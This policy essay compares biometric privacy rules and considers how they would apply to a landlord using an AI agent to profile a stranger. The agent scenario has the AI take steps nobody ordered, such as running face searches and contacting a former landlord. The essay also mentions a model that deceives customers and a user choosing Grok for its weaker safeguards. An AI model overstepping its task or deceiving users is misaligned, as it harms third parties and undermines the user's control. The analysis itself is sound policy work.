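
Lawyers' fees help make a penalty likely. *Who Benefits from BIPA*, a study by the industry group Chamber of Progress, found that these fees averaged $11.5 million in eight consumer settlements, while individuals averaged $506. The group meant this as a criticism, but the fees are also why lawyers look for violations.

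Ring's choice of where to offer face recognition on its doorbells gives a rough indication of which laws companies fear. Its help page, *Familiar Faces*, lists the places where the company withholds the feature. Washington State is not on the list, although it has a biometric law. Like the Texas law, Washington's leaves enforcement to the attorney general, but Texas has collected billions of dollars and Washington has no comparable settlement. The enforcement record may not fully explain why Ring treats the two states differently, because their laws also differ in wording.

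Companies have had to guess at some of the legal risk. *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* (2022), a study of how the Illinois Act applies to software that analyzes faces, found that most suits settled before a court had clarified the technical questions. This uncertainty leads cautious companies to withhold harmless products, as Google did with its art app, and gives bolder ones an argument for going ahead.

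Police officers in San Francisco and Austin could expect almost no penalty for breaking facial recognition rules. In Detroit, officers can be fired for breaking them and a federal judge can enforce the policy, which is probably one reason officers there have followed the rules so far.

### Neighbors, contractors and state lines

In some cases, users looked for ways around a rule. Police barred from using facial recognition could email a photograph to another town's police in seconds and ask them to run the search, but employers could not move their fingerprint clocks out of Illinois, because their workers were there.

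Officials in cities with bans disagree about whether police may use facial recognition matches from others. Police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, told The Markup that they could use matches from another law enforcement agency but, unlike Northampton's police, not from a business. In Boston, an aide to the councilor who wrote the ban confirmed that police might have access through other agencies.

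In Minneapolis, the only city with counts from before and after its ban, far more facial recognition use stopped than moved to other departments. Asking another department to run a search is slow and leaves an email that a reporter can request.

New Orleans is the exception, probably because the forbidden tool was more convenient. Project NOLA's alerts went straight to officers' phones, while the lawful searches were slow. A rule is much harder to follow when the forbidden tool is free and works better than the permitted one.

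Facial recognition was also used more loosely once it moved to Project NOLA. Stanley reports that officers asked the group to trace the earlier movements of suspects already in custody. When an arrested person appeared to belong to a gang, the group's staff looked up his associates on social media and added their pictures to the watch list, according to Matthew Wollenweber, the engineer who obtained the emails. The council had never debated these uses, because its ordinance concerned searches for suspects in listed crimes.

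Companies moved toward customers or places the rules did not cover. Clearview turned to government agencies, and Ring sells its feature in Indiana but not in Illinois. By staying out of Illinois, Ring made a mail carrier in Chicago better off without making anyone in Indiana worse off. After Clearview changed customers, by contrast, the main users of its database were agencies that can arrest or deport the people in it.

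### Amendments, reversals and expiry dates

Several of the rules were short-lived or have an end date.

| Rule | Began | End |
|---|---|---|
| New Orleans police ban | December 2020 | The council reversed it in July 2022 |
| Illinois damages for every scan | February 2023 | The legislature amended the Act in August 2024 |
| Rite Aid's five-year ban | December 2023 | The company closed its last stores in October 2025 |
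| Bar on Clearview's sales to Illinois police | May 2022 | Expires in May 2027 |
| Court supervision of Detroit's rules | June 2024 | Expires in June 2028 |

A settlement is hard to weaken while it lasts, because a judge can enforce it, but it expires on a known date. An ordinance has no expiration date, but a council majority can repeal it whenever crime rises, as the New Orleans council did.

The Illinois Act's duty to get consent has lasted 18 years, although businesses persuaded the legislature to cut the damages. One likely reason is that many people and law firms now have a stake in it. San Francisco's ban has lasted seven years without a similar group behind it, even though voters loosened the city's other surveillance rules. New Orleans, which dropped its ban, had a mayor, a police superintendent and a district attorney who all wanted the technology back, so crime alone does not explain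 why the two cities differed.

A rule's expiry matters more because the software still exists afterward. Johnson and colleagues found laws and policies aimed at banning an algorithm's use, but none aimed at banning its development. When the Illinois bar on police sales ends, Clearview will still have its database and can sign up departments the next day.

Public opposition has sometimes protected people without a rule. Stanley writes that Chicago and Detroit invested in live face recognition years ago and never turned it on, after realizing how unpopular it would be. That restraint had no end date, but it gave nobody a right to complain if a later police chief decided to use the system.

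### Why consent works at a time clock and fails for strangers

A consent rule works only if the deployer can reach people before scanning them, and they understand what is happening, can refuse, and would notice if nobody asked. A fingerprint time clock meets these conditions, except that workers are less free to refuse when their jobs depend on agreeing.

The lawsuits are concentrated where the conditions hold. Workers brought 58% of the federal suits that Fensom and colleagues examined, and 83% of the workers' suits concerned fingerprints. Consumers brought the other 42%, mostly over face scans and often over products they had chosen to use, such as virtual makeup or online exams. Fensom and colleagues had no separate category for plaintiffs with no connection to the company. In the industry group's study, workplace timekeeping accounted for 88% of all suits, probably a higher share because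 the study was not limited to federal court.

Most of the conditions fail together when the person is a stranger to the company. Facebook could ask its members for permission, but it had no way to ask a nonmember whose friend had posted a picture of him. Clearview has a harder problem because it doesn't know whose faces it has copied, and the natural way to find out is to compute the faceprints it needs permission to make. Its opt-out for Illinois residents has the same flaw.

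Courts are also less sympathetic when the photographs were already online. Hartzog criticizes the Act for not addressing data that is already public, and quotes the judicial maxim that "there can be no privacy in that which is already public." The appeals court in the Clearview class action called the claims of people outside the four favored states speculative, partly because their photographs were already online.

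The Act did constrain Clearview, and it also kept Ring's feature out of Chicago. An ACLU lawyer told Canadian legislators, according to openparliament.ca, that the law had enabled the group to hold Clearview accountable. In both cases, though, the law operated as a ban because consent was impossible to get.

This kind of accidental ban protects strangers very well when the company obeys it. But it depends on the company having money to lose, and on a court accepting that a brief scan counts, which is the point Clayton Zellmer lost on. A legislature that wants to protect passers-by would do better to state which scans are forbidden, as Portland did, than to require signatures that no one can collect.

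Hartzog also thinks that consent is a poor foundation even where a company can get it. People click "I Agree" to get on with their day, and their permission then justifies whatever the company does next. The time clock cases partly support this view, though the Act requires companies to delete the data and bars them from selling it regardless of what a worker signs.

### Known cases and missing studies

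These comparisons cover only cases that somebody discovered. Austin's police may have had other searches done by departments whose emails nobody has requested. Compliance also goes unnoticed, since a Portland grocer who decided against buying face recognition would leave no lawsuit or news story. The known cases therefore probably understate both how often people break the rules and how often they follow them, and it is hard to say which they understate more.

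Motives are also hard to identify, because companies drop products for several reasons at once. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 algorithms, 24 of which organizations had abandoned, mostly by choice. Few organizations explained why, and the researchers warn that pressure from shareholders or poor financial forecasts may lie behind the public reasons. They also picked cases with plenty of public documents, which favors the ones that reporters had covered.

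Rite Aid's case is hard to classify. *The Fall of an Algorithm* uses the FTC's ban as an example of a system that ended through law, but its timeline shows that the company stopped using the system in 2020, after the Reuters investigation. A count of regulatory successes could include the case or leave it out.

No study seems to estimate how biometric privacy laws changed what companies do. The existing numbers cover lawsuits. Fensom and colleagues, who work for the consulting firm Analysis Group, had reviewers record the industry, type of scan and type of plaintiff in each of the 909 federal suits. Their data help show who sues, but not how many employers added consent forms, and they omit suits that stayed in state court. The Chamber of Progress described its own paper as the first in-depth analysis of filings under the Act. The study of 268 cities and violent crime measured the effect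 of police adopting face recognition, not the effect of banning it.

Without such a study, both sides rely on examples. ITIF's *Updates to Illinois Biometric Privacy Law Too Small a Step* (2024), a statement from the think tank that also opposed San Francisco's ban, says the Act has led companies to limit what they offer in Illinois "or even pull out of the state entirely." The withheld doorbells and selfie app support the claim about limits. Among these cases, the closest example of a company leaving is Clearview canceling its private accounts in Illinois, which the law's supporters count as a success.

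The doorbells are better evidence than most, and researchers could extend that comparison between states. They could record whether each face or voice feature in several hundred apps and devices was available in Illinois and in neighboring states before and after the Six Flags ruling of January 2019. If availability fell by 10 percentage points in Illinois and by two in Indiana, the law's effect would be about eight points, assuming the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend. Archived help pages and app store listings might supply much of the data. Data on employers would be harder to collect, because their consent forms are kept in personnel files.

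## What carries over to deployers of general AI systems

Suppose a woman views an apartment and leaves without giving her name. The landlord gives an AI agent a picture of her from the hallway camera and asks who she is and whether she would be a good tenant. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out its own steps toward a goal. This one runs the picture through a face search site, follows the results to her employer and social media accounts, looks for evictions in court records and writes a profile of her, after which the landlord rents to somebody else.

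In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that most of this is feasible. According to the news site 404 Media, they connected Meta's smart glasses to PimEyes, a face search site open to the public. A language model picked names out of the pages PimEyes returned, and people-search sites supplied home addresses. The students had to write software to join these services, but an agent can now do most of that work from a one-sentence instruction.

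The landlord is a deployer and the woman is a third party, as in the biometric cases. But legislators wrote most biometric rules with a dedicated scanner or database in mind, and he has only a subscription to a general product that also drafts his letters.

### Models, uses or companies

Legislators can regulate how developers build AI models, how people use them, or the companies that develop them. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, wants rules on use. It argues that if someone hurts another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not restrict how hammers are made. It also argues that rules on model development would burden small developers without changing whether a criminal is liable for fraud. *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an IEEE Spectrum article of February 2026, takes the same position in its title.

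Most state legislators already work this way. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, reviewed state AI bills and found that most do not regulate how developers build AI systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) found that 2.9% of that year's bills concerned the most advanced models, while 11.7% concerned automated or high-risk decisions and 9.6% employment.

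The biometric cases support a16z on one important point, that some harms come only from how a system is used. Testing the software alone would not have revealed the flaws in Rite Aid's watchlist. Madison Square Garden's system recognized Kelly Conlon correctly, so a more accurate model would not have helped her.

The lawsuits and bans give less support to the hammer comparison, because punishing the user works only if somebody finds out what the user did. A person hit with a hammer knows it and can often say who did it, but most of the people whose faces Project NOLA scanned on Bourbon Street did not know they were being scanned.

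Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reject both approaches for the most advanced systems. Their main example of a rule on models is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. About two weeks before the governor vetoed it in 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and coding because it worked through problems step by step before answering. The bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. They argue that a rule covering only models with dangerous properties would be worse, because developers would have a reason not to look for those properties.

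Critics of rules on use object that legislators cannot foresee all the uses of a general system, and that users cannot detect some of its dangers. For example, a model that learned in training to deceive people may deceive its own customers. Such rules can also be very broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan read a 2025 Texas bill as possibly requiring a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

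They would instead regulate companies that spend heavily on advanced AI, with $1 billion a year as an example threshold. The rules would cover a company's security and internal procedures as well as its models. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht also wants policy to focus on the companies that build AI and on who controls data, computing power and models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expressly leave face recognition aside, but the biometric record is relevant to their idea. Restricting one supplier often protected more people than restricting each of its customers. Ring kept its feature away from everyone in Illinois, and the Clearview order took away private customers' access nationwide. But these suppliers were not always large. Lawyers valued Clearview at $225 million in 2024, less than a quarter of the annual spending required to meet the sample threshold, and Project NOLA began adding face recognition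 cameras after receiving an $87,000 bequest. A spending threshold may suit dangers that only the richest developers can create, such as help with biological weapons, but it does not reliably identify who can harm strangers.

Other proposals don't fall on either side of the dispute. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends looking at the whole chain of risk behind a use, including the parts that are not AI. In the landlord's case, the chain includes the face search site and the sites that sell home addresses, and a rule on either would apply no matter which AI product he chose. An article in Fortune (2026) argues for continuous checks on AI in real use, because nobody can test a system in advance with tools that do not exist yet. Rite Aid would have had to do something similar if it had gone back to face recognition. Continuous checks are practical for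 a drugstore chain but much less so for a landlord with a dozen apartments.

### Duties on deployers in Europe

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed duties for deployers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for recruiting, credit scoring or identifying people remotely by face. Under the version adopted in 2024, these deployers must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor its performance and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also tell people when the system helps make certain decisions about them. The high-risk list does not include private renting as a category.

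None of these duties applies yet. According to National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruiting to December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. Illinois has required employers to get consent for fingerprint clocks since 2008, almost 20 years before a comparable European duty for hiring software will start.

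The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude ones. The European Commission announced that the ban began to apply on December 2, 2026. The Act had already banned building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras, a practice much like Clearview's business. Each ban, like Portland's ordinance, prohibits one specific practice, so it is easier to tell whether a company has broken it than whether the company's oversight of a hiring system is good enough.

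### Colorado, California and the frontier laws

Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024, but it never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026. The law firm Davis Polk describes the new law as decidedly narrower, since it drops the old law's requirements for risk-management programs and impact assessments, along with its duty of reasonable care.

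The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies from January 1, 2027. It covers AI output that materially influences a decision about someone's housing, job, education, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. The deployer must give notice that it uses such a system, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played and how to find out its name, developer and data sources. That person can then have wrong data corrected and ask for a review by a trained person with authority to overrule the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable." The deployer must keep its records for three years.

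An explanation given after a decision is more useful to a third party than a consent form. Workers in Illinois sign a release before they have any reason to care about the system, whereas a tenant in Colorado learns about it once she has lost an apartment because of it.

The law is much easier on suppliers of general AI. It exempts a chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids them. In a discrimination suit, a developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed or agreed to. A chatbot company can therefore largely avoid the law's requirements by adding a sentence to its terms. The landlord probably can't rely on the exemption, because it depends on what "a person" intends and he intends such a use. Another provision cancels contract terms that make one company pay for the other's own discrimination, so a developer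 that marketed its product for tenant screening could not make landlords pay for the developer's discrimination.

Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties. If he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must first give the violator 60 days to fix it, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming that covering the state's employers, landlords, schools and lenders would take one person two days a week. The department can move other staff to the task, but judging by the budget, legislators expected few cases.

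Businesses still think the law demands too much too soon. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least 12 months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. The attorney general's office had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations," a promise that does not bind it. The privacy group EPIC and two other organizations asked for stronger rules. Both sides were responding to a hearing that the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) had set for October 26. Davis Polk notes that the start date depends on the office finishing its rules in time.

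California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day and also cover housing. They let people opt out of a decision by software or appeal it to a human. Colorado's law has no minimum size, but Zweifel-Keegan explains that California's rules apply only to businesses that have about $28 million or more in yearly revenue, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue by selling or sharing data. The rules also apply only when software substantially replaces the human decision. A landlord with a dozen apartments who reads the agent's profile before deciding is exempt on both counts.

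Three other state laws bind only developers, so landlords and police departments have no duties under them. California's SB 53 already requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027, and the law firm Morrison Foerster reports that the Illinois law will add yearly independent audits from 2028.

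### What AI companies forbid their customers

AI companies set their own rules. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers from building facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, or classifying people by personal traits or biometric data. They also forbid automating high-stakes housing decisions without human review. The landlord's request almost certainly breaks the rule against classifying people, because it has the agent profile the woman.

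Companies also train models to refuse requests to identify people. When OpenAI first let GPT-4 read images in 2023, it reported that the model refused more than 98% of these requests in its tests. Anthropic tells customers in its technical documentation that its Claude models can't be used to name people in images.

These refusals concern what the model recognizes in a face, so they may not stop an agent from sending the picture to a face search site and reading the results, or from finding a name on a badge or a parked van. TechCrunch reported that people were using OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 to work out where photographs had been taken, which doesn't require face recognition.

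The companies are well placed to enforce their policies because they can review requests on their own servers, whereas a city council that bans police face searches cannot see the searches. OpenAI publishes reports on accounts it has banned. In October 2025, these included accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that had asked for help planning surveillance of social media. But companies choose which cases to publish, and OpenAI and its competitors do not seem to publish how many ordinary customers they catch profiling private individuals, or how many they miss.

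Experience with biometric suppliers suggests that users may ignore a usage policy. Clearview forbade police to share their accounts, but an officer in Leander ran searches for Austin's detectives anyway. Even if the AI company enforces its policy by closing the landlord's account, nobody has to tell the woman in the hallway why, or even that it happened.

### The suits over Grok

In October 2026 an Illinois resident, Cesar Padilla, sued under the Illinois Act over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026), he had uploaded selfies and asked for new images, including a professional headshot. He alleges that Grok "captured biometrics" from the selfies and kept faceprints without written consent. Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* describes a proposed class action in federal court for users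 who upload photographs of their faces to get edited images.

Other AI companies face similar claims. A man named Adams sued Google after its Gemini chatbot edited a photo he had uploaded himself, according to the Illinois radio station Cities 92.9. The law firm Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026) sued Meta on September 4, accusing it of using photos of Facebook and Instagram users to build generative AI as well as face recognition.

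Padilla and Adams are much like a worker who clocks in by fingerprint. They knew which company had their pictures and handed them over on purpose, and a consent screen would have resolved most of their complaint. Their suits could make AI companies ask users for permission but do nothing for a person whose picture someone else uploads. That person would also have to get past the ruling that defeated Clayton Zellmer's claim against Facebook, which held that the Act does not cover numbers that cannot identify anyone. Image editors have to preserve the look of a face but don't need to match it to a name.

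People who appear in other people's pictures have relied on different laws. An international uproar began in January 2026 after users had Grok produce sexualized images of real people, including minors. Biometric Update suggested then that the Illinois Act might work better than the new laws some countries were considering. Instead, four people sued the company in California over images of themselves. The company wants to move the case to Texas and have it paused during related criminal proceedings, KQED reports. The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon also sued in November (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). They allege that Grok's "spicy mode" was built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026).

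All of these suits are against the supplier, though users typed the requests. One plaintiff's lawyer told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that police had said the man who made images of the plaintiff used Grok because it was more responsive to his prompts than other models. If that is right, he compared products and picked the one with the weakest safeguards, so the other models' refusals did not protect her.

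In July the plaintiffs' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser added Stability AI as a defendant. The firm says the company released downloadable models without adequate safeguards and that others used them to build "nudify" apps. The claim will test whether a developer can be liable to people harmed by copies it no longer controls.

### Who should be able to sue

In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, Goldberg and Hansen (2025) argue against letting individuals enforce AI laws. Both work at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies. They accept that people with real injuries should be able to sue under existing laws against discrimination, fraud and defective products, but they object to suits for fixed sums over violations that hurt nobody. They call the Illinois Act the "poster child" for such suits.

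They also give a reason specific to AI. When an AI system makes a mistake, the fault may lie with the developer, the deployer or the user, and finding out which takes an investigation. An attorney general investigates before suing and can then order a fix, while a private lawyer gains by suing everyone first. They cite California, whose attorney general said that 75% of companies that received notice of a privacy violation corrected it. They add that a class settlement over paperwork might end the claim of a class member who had suffered real harm.

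The paper's point about assigning fault is good, though Illinois judges have divided responsibility between employers and suppliers by asking who controlled the data. Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. Goldberg and Hansen repeat the Chamber of Progress's comparison of average payouts and lawyers' fees, but this compares one person's payment with the fee for representing a whole class. In the Facebook case, the lawyers received 15% of the settlement fund.

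They also write that nobody should be penalized for using AI unless the use was malicious and caused specific harm. Under that standard, no regulator could have fined Rite Aid, because the FTC accused the company of carelessness, not malice.

Supporters of private suits can point to the 13 years in which the Texas attorney general never enforced the state's biometric law, and to Colorado's part-time position. Hartzog defends the Illinois Act on the grounds that privacy harm is real but hard to prove, an argument that applies more strongly to an agent's search than to a fingerprint scan. The Illinois Act exempts government agencies, but EPIC's *AI Legislation Scorecard* (2024) says they should meet the same standards as companies where applicable.

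State legislators have mostly sided with Goldberg and Hansen on general AI laws. Colorado's law states twice that it creates no new private right of action, and Vermont legislators' first change to an AI bill was to remove one. But legislators have accepted such rights for narrower harms. California's law on companion chatbots lets people sue operators whose violations harm them, according to The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*. Several states have passed or are considering a right to sue for people shown in sexual deepfakes, according to the law firm Wiley's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*. A federal bill would go much further. It would require consent before a company uses personal data for AI and would cancel contract terms that force people into arbitration or bar class actions, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Accountability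 and Personal Data Protection Act*.

A deepfake victim can use a right to sue because she usually learns about the picture when she or someone she knows sees it. A rejected tenant knows only that the landlord never called, so she can't use a right to sue until someone tells her about the profile. Colorado requires the landlord to tell her but doesn't let her sue him if he fails to. That is a gap even on Goldberg and Hansen's view, because a person who never gets the notice may have a discrimination claim and not know it.

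### The landlord under each kind of rule

The table applies the rules to the landlord as if he lived in each place in turn.

| Rule | Does it apply to the landlord? | What the woman gets |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois consent law | Possibly, if the search uses a faceprint | $1,000 or $5,000, if she finds out and sues |
| Texas biometric law | Possibly, on the same condition | Nothing directly, since only the attorney general can sue |
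| FTC order | No, it binds one named company | Nothing |
| Portland's ban | Probably not inside a private apartment | $1,000 for each day, if it does apply |
| City police bans | No | Nothing |
| Clearview order | It keeps him from using Clearview | Protection she does not have to ask for |
| Colorado's AI law | Yes, if he turns down her application | An explanation, corrections and perhaps a human review |
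| EU AI Act | Possibly, but not before December 2027 | Perhaps notice that he used the system |
| Frontier AI laws | No | Nothing |
| AI company's usage policy | Yes | Nothing directly |

In Illinois, it is hard to tell who scanned her. The Act counts a scan of face geometry as a biometric identifier, but not a photograph. If the face search site computes the faceprint on its own servers and returns links, the site is the obvious defendant. She could argue that the landlord obtained information based on her faceprint, which the Act also covers, but a lawyer is unlikely to take the case for a single $1,000 payment. The site or the agent's supplier would be a better target, because either could have thousands of victims.

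Texas's new exemption for AI development would not protect the landlord, because he used the system to identify a specific person. But to enforce the law, the attorney general would first have to learn about a search done on a laptop in someone's home.

In Colorado, the result depends on whether she applied. If she did and the profile counted against her, the landlord has 30 days to tell her what the agent contributed. If she only came to look, he can say that he made no decision about her. The law also exempts fraud-prevention technology, including "consumer identification," so he might claim that he was only checking visitors' identities. Large property managers will probably send the explanations, because they have lawyers and use the same software for thousands of applicants. A small landlord has to report on himself, and the state is unlikely to notice if he doesn't.

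Under the European rules, a person who changes the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties, including testing and documentation. Remote face identification is on the high-risk list, so the landlord might have more duties than an ordinary deployer. But a regulator seems unlikely to ask an owner of a dozen apartments for technical documentation.

Existing discrimination law applies to the landlord everywhere in the United States. If his AI agent reports that a prospective tenant is pregnant or was born abroad and he turns her away for that reason, he breaks federal housing law, whichever tool he used. This is the strongest form of Goldberg and Hansen's argument that no new right is necessary. But the best evidence of the discrimination is the agent's profile of her, which is stored in his account.

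### No scanner to ban

Facebook could shut down Tag Suggestions and leave the rest of its service running. An AI agent has no separate feature for profiling strangers, because it does this with the same searching and reading it uses to compare boiler prices. San Francisco's ban was so broad that it turned out to cover city employees' iPhones. A rule against obtaining any software that could help identify a face would now cover much of what a city buys.

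A ban could instead cover the conduct, such as identifying a stranger from a photograph without her consent, but enforcing it would depend on evidence of what each user did. Workers can see a fingerprint clock on the wall, and reporters found Rite Aid's cameras by walking through its stores. The landlord's search leaves a record only in his account, on the AI company's servers and at the face search site. The woman can't see these records or demand them without a court case. The supplier also held the useful records in Minneapolis, where the only reliable count of searches came from the sheriff who ran them.

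There are no such records if he uses a model he has downloaded. Developers can close an account, but they can't recall a downloaded copy. Switching between online products is also easy. A detective in Austin needed a willing officer in Leander, while a landlord whose chatbot refuses can try another one in a minute, as the man in the Grok case apparently did.

But downloading a model does not give him a database of faces. A model may recognize a film star whose picture appeared thousands of times in its training data, but it is unlikely to recognize a woman with a few photographs online. To identify her, he still needs a service that has collected billions of pictures and their links. There are far fewer of these services than AI models, and courts and regulators have already shown that they can restrict one. Rules on face search databases should therefore carry over to general AI better than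 rules on the software that sends the query. They will not help when the agent finds her name some other way.

### Steps that nobody ordered

The landlord asked the agent who the woman was and whether she would be a good tenant. To answer, the agent might use a face search site, look up her partner and write to her last landlord, though he asked for none of these. Project NOLA's staff also went beyond the original task when they looked up an arrested man's associates and added them to a watch list, but in that case people made the choice, and an engineer later found their emails.

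Several of the biometric rules depend on what a person meant to do. Minneapolis forbids city staff to "knowingly" request information from face recognition. An officer who gives an AI agent a picture and asks for leads may never learn that it ran a face search, and then he probably hasn't broken the rule. The Illinois Act is better suited to agents because an employer or landlord can be liable for negligence and owe $1,000 even if he didn't intend the scan.

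Colorado's law is less clear about steps that nobody planned. A developer sued for discrimination can respond that it never intended or marketed its agent for tenant screening. The landlord is still responsible for his own decision, but he may not know which sites the agent used. The developer has to explain to him how the system works only if it sold the system for tenant screening. If it didn't, he would have to explain the system to the woman without anyone having explained it to him.

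Suppliers could prevent much of this by having agents get the user's approval before sending a stranger's face to another site, much as the judge in the ProctorU case suggested for Amazon's face matching. The transfer would then be the user's choice, not a step the agent took on its own. The agent could also keep a list of every site it used and what it sent there. Colorado deployers must keep for three years the records they need to show compliance, so a landlord who uses an agent to choose tenants may already need such a list.
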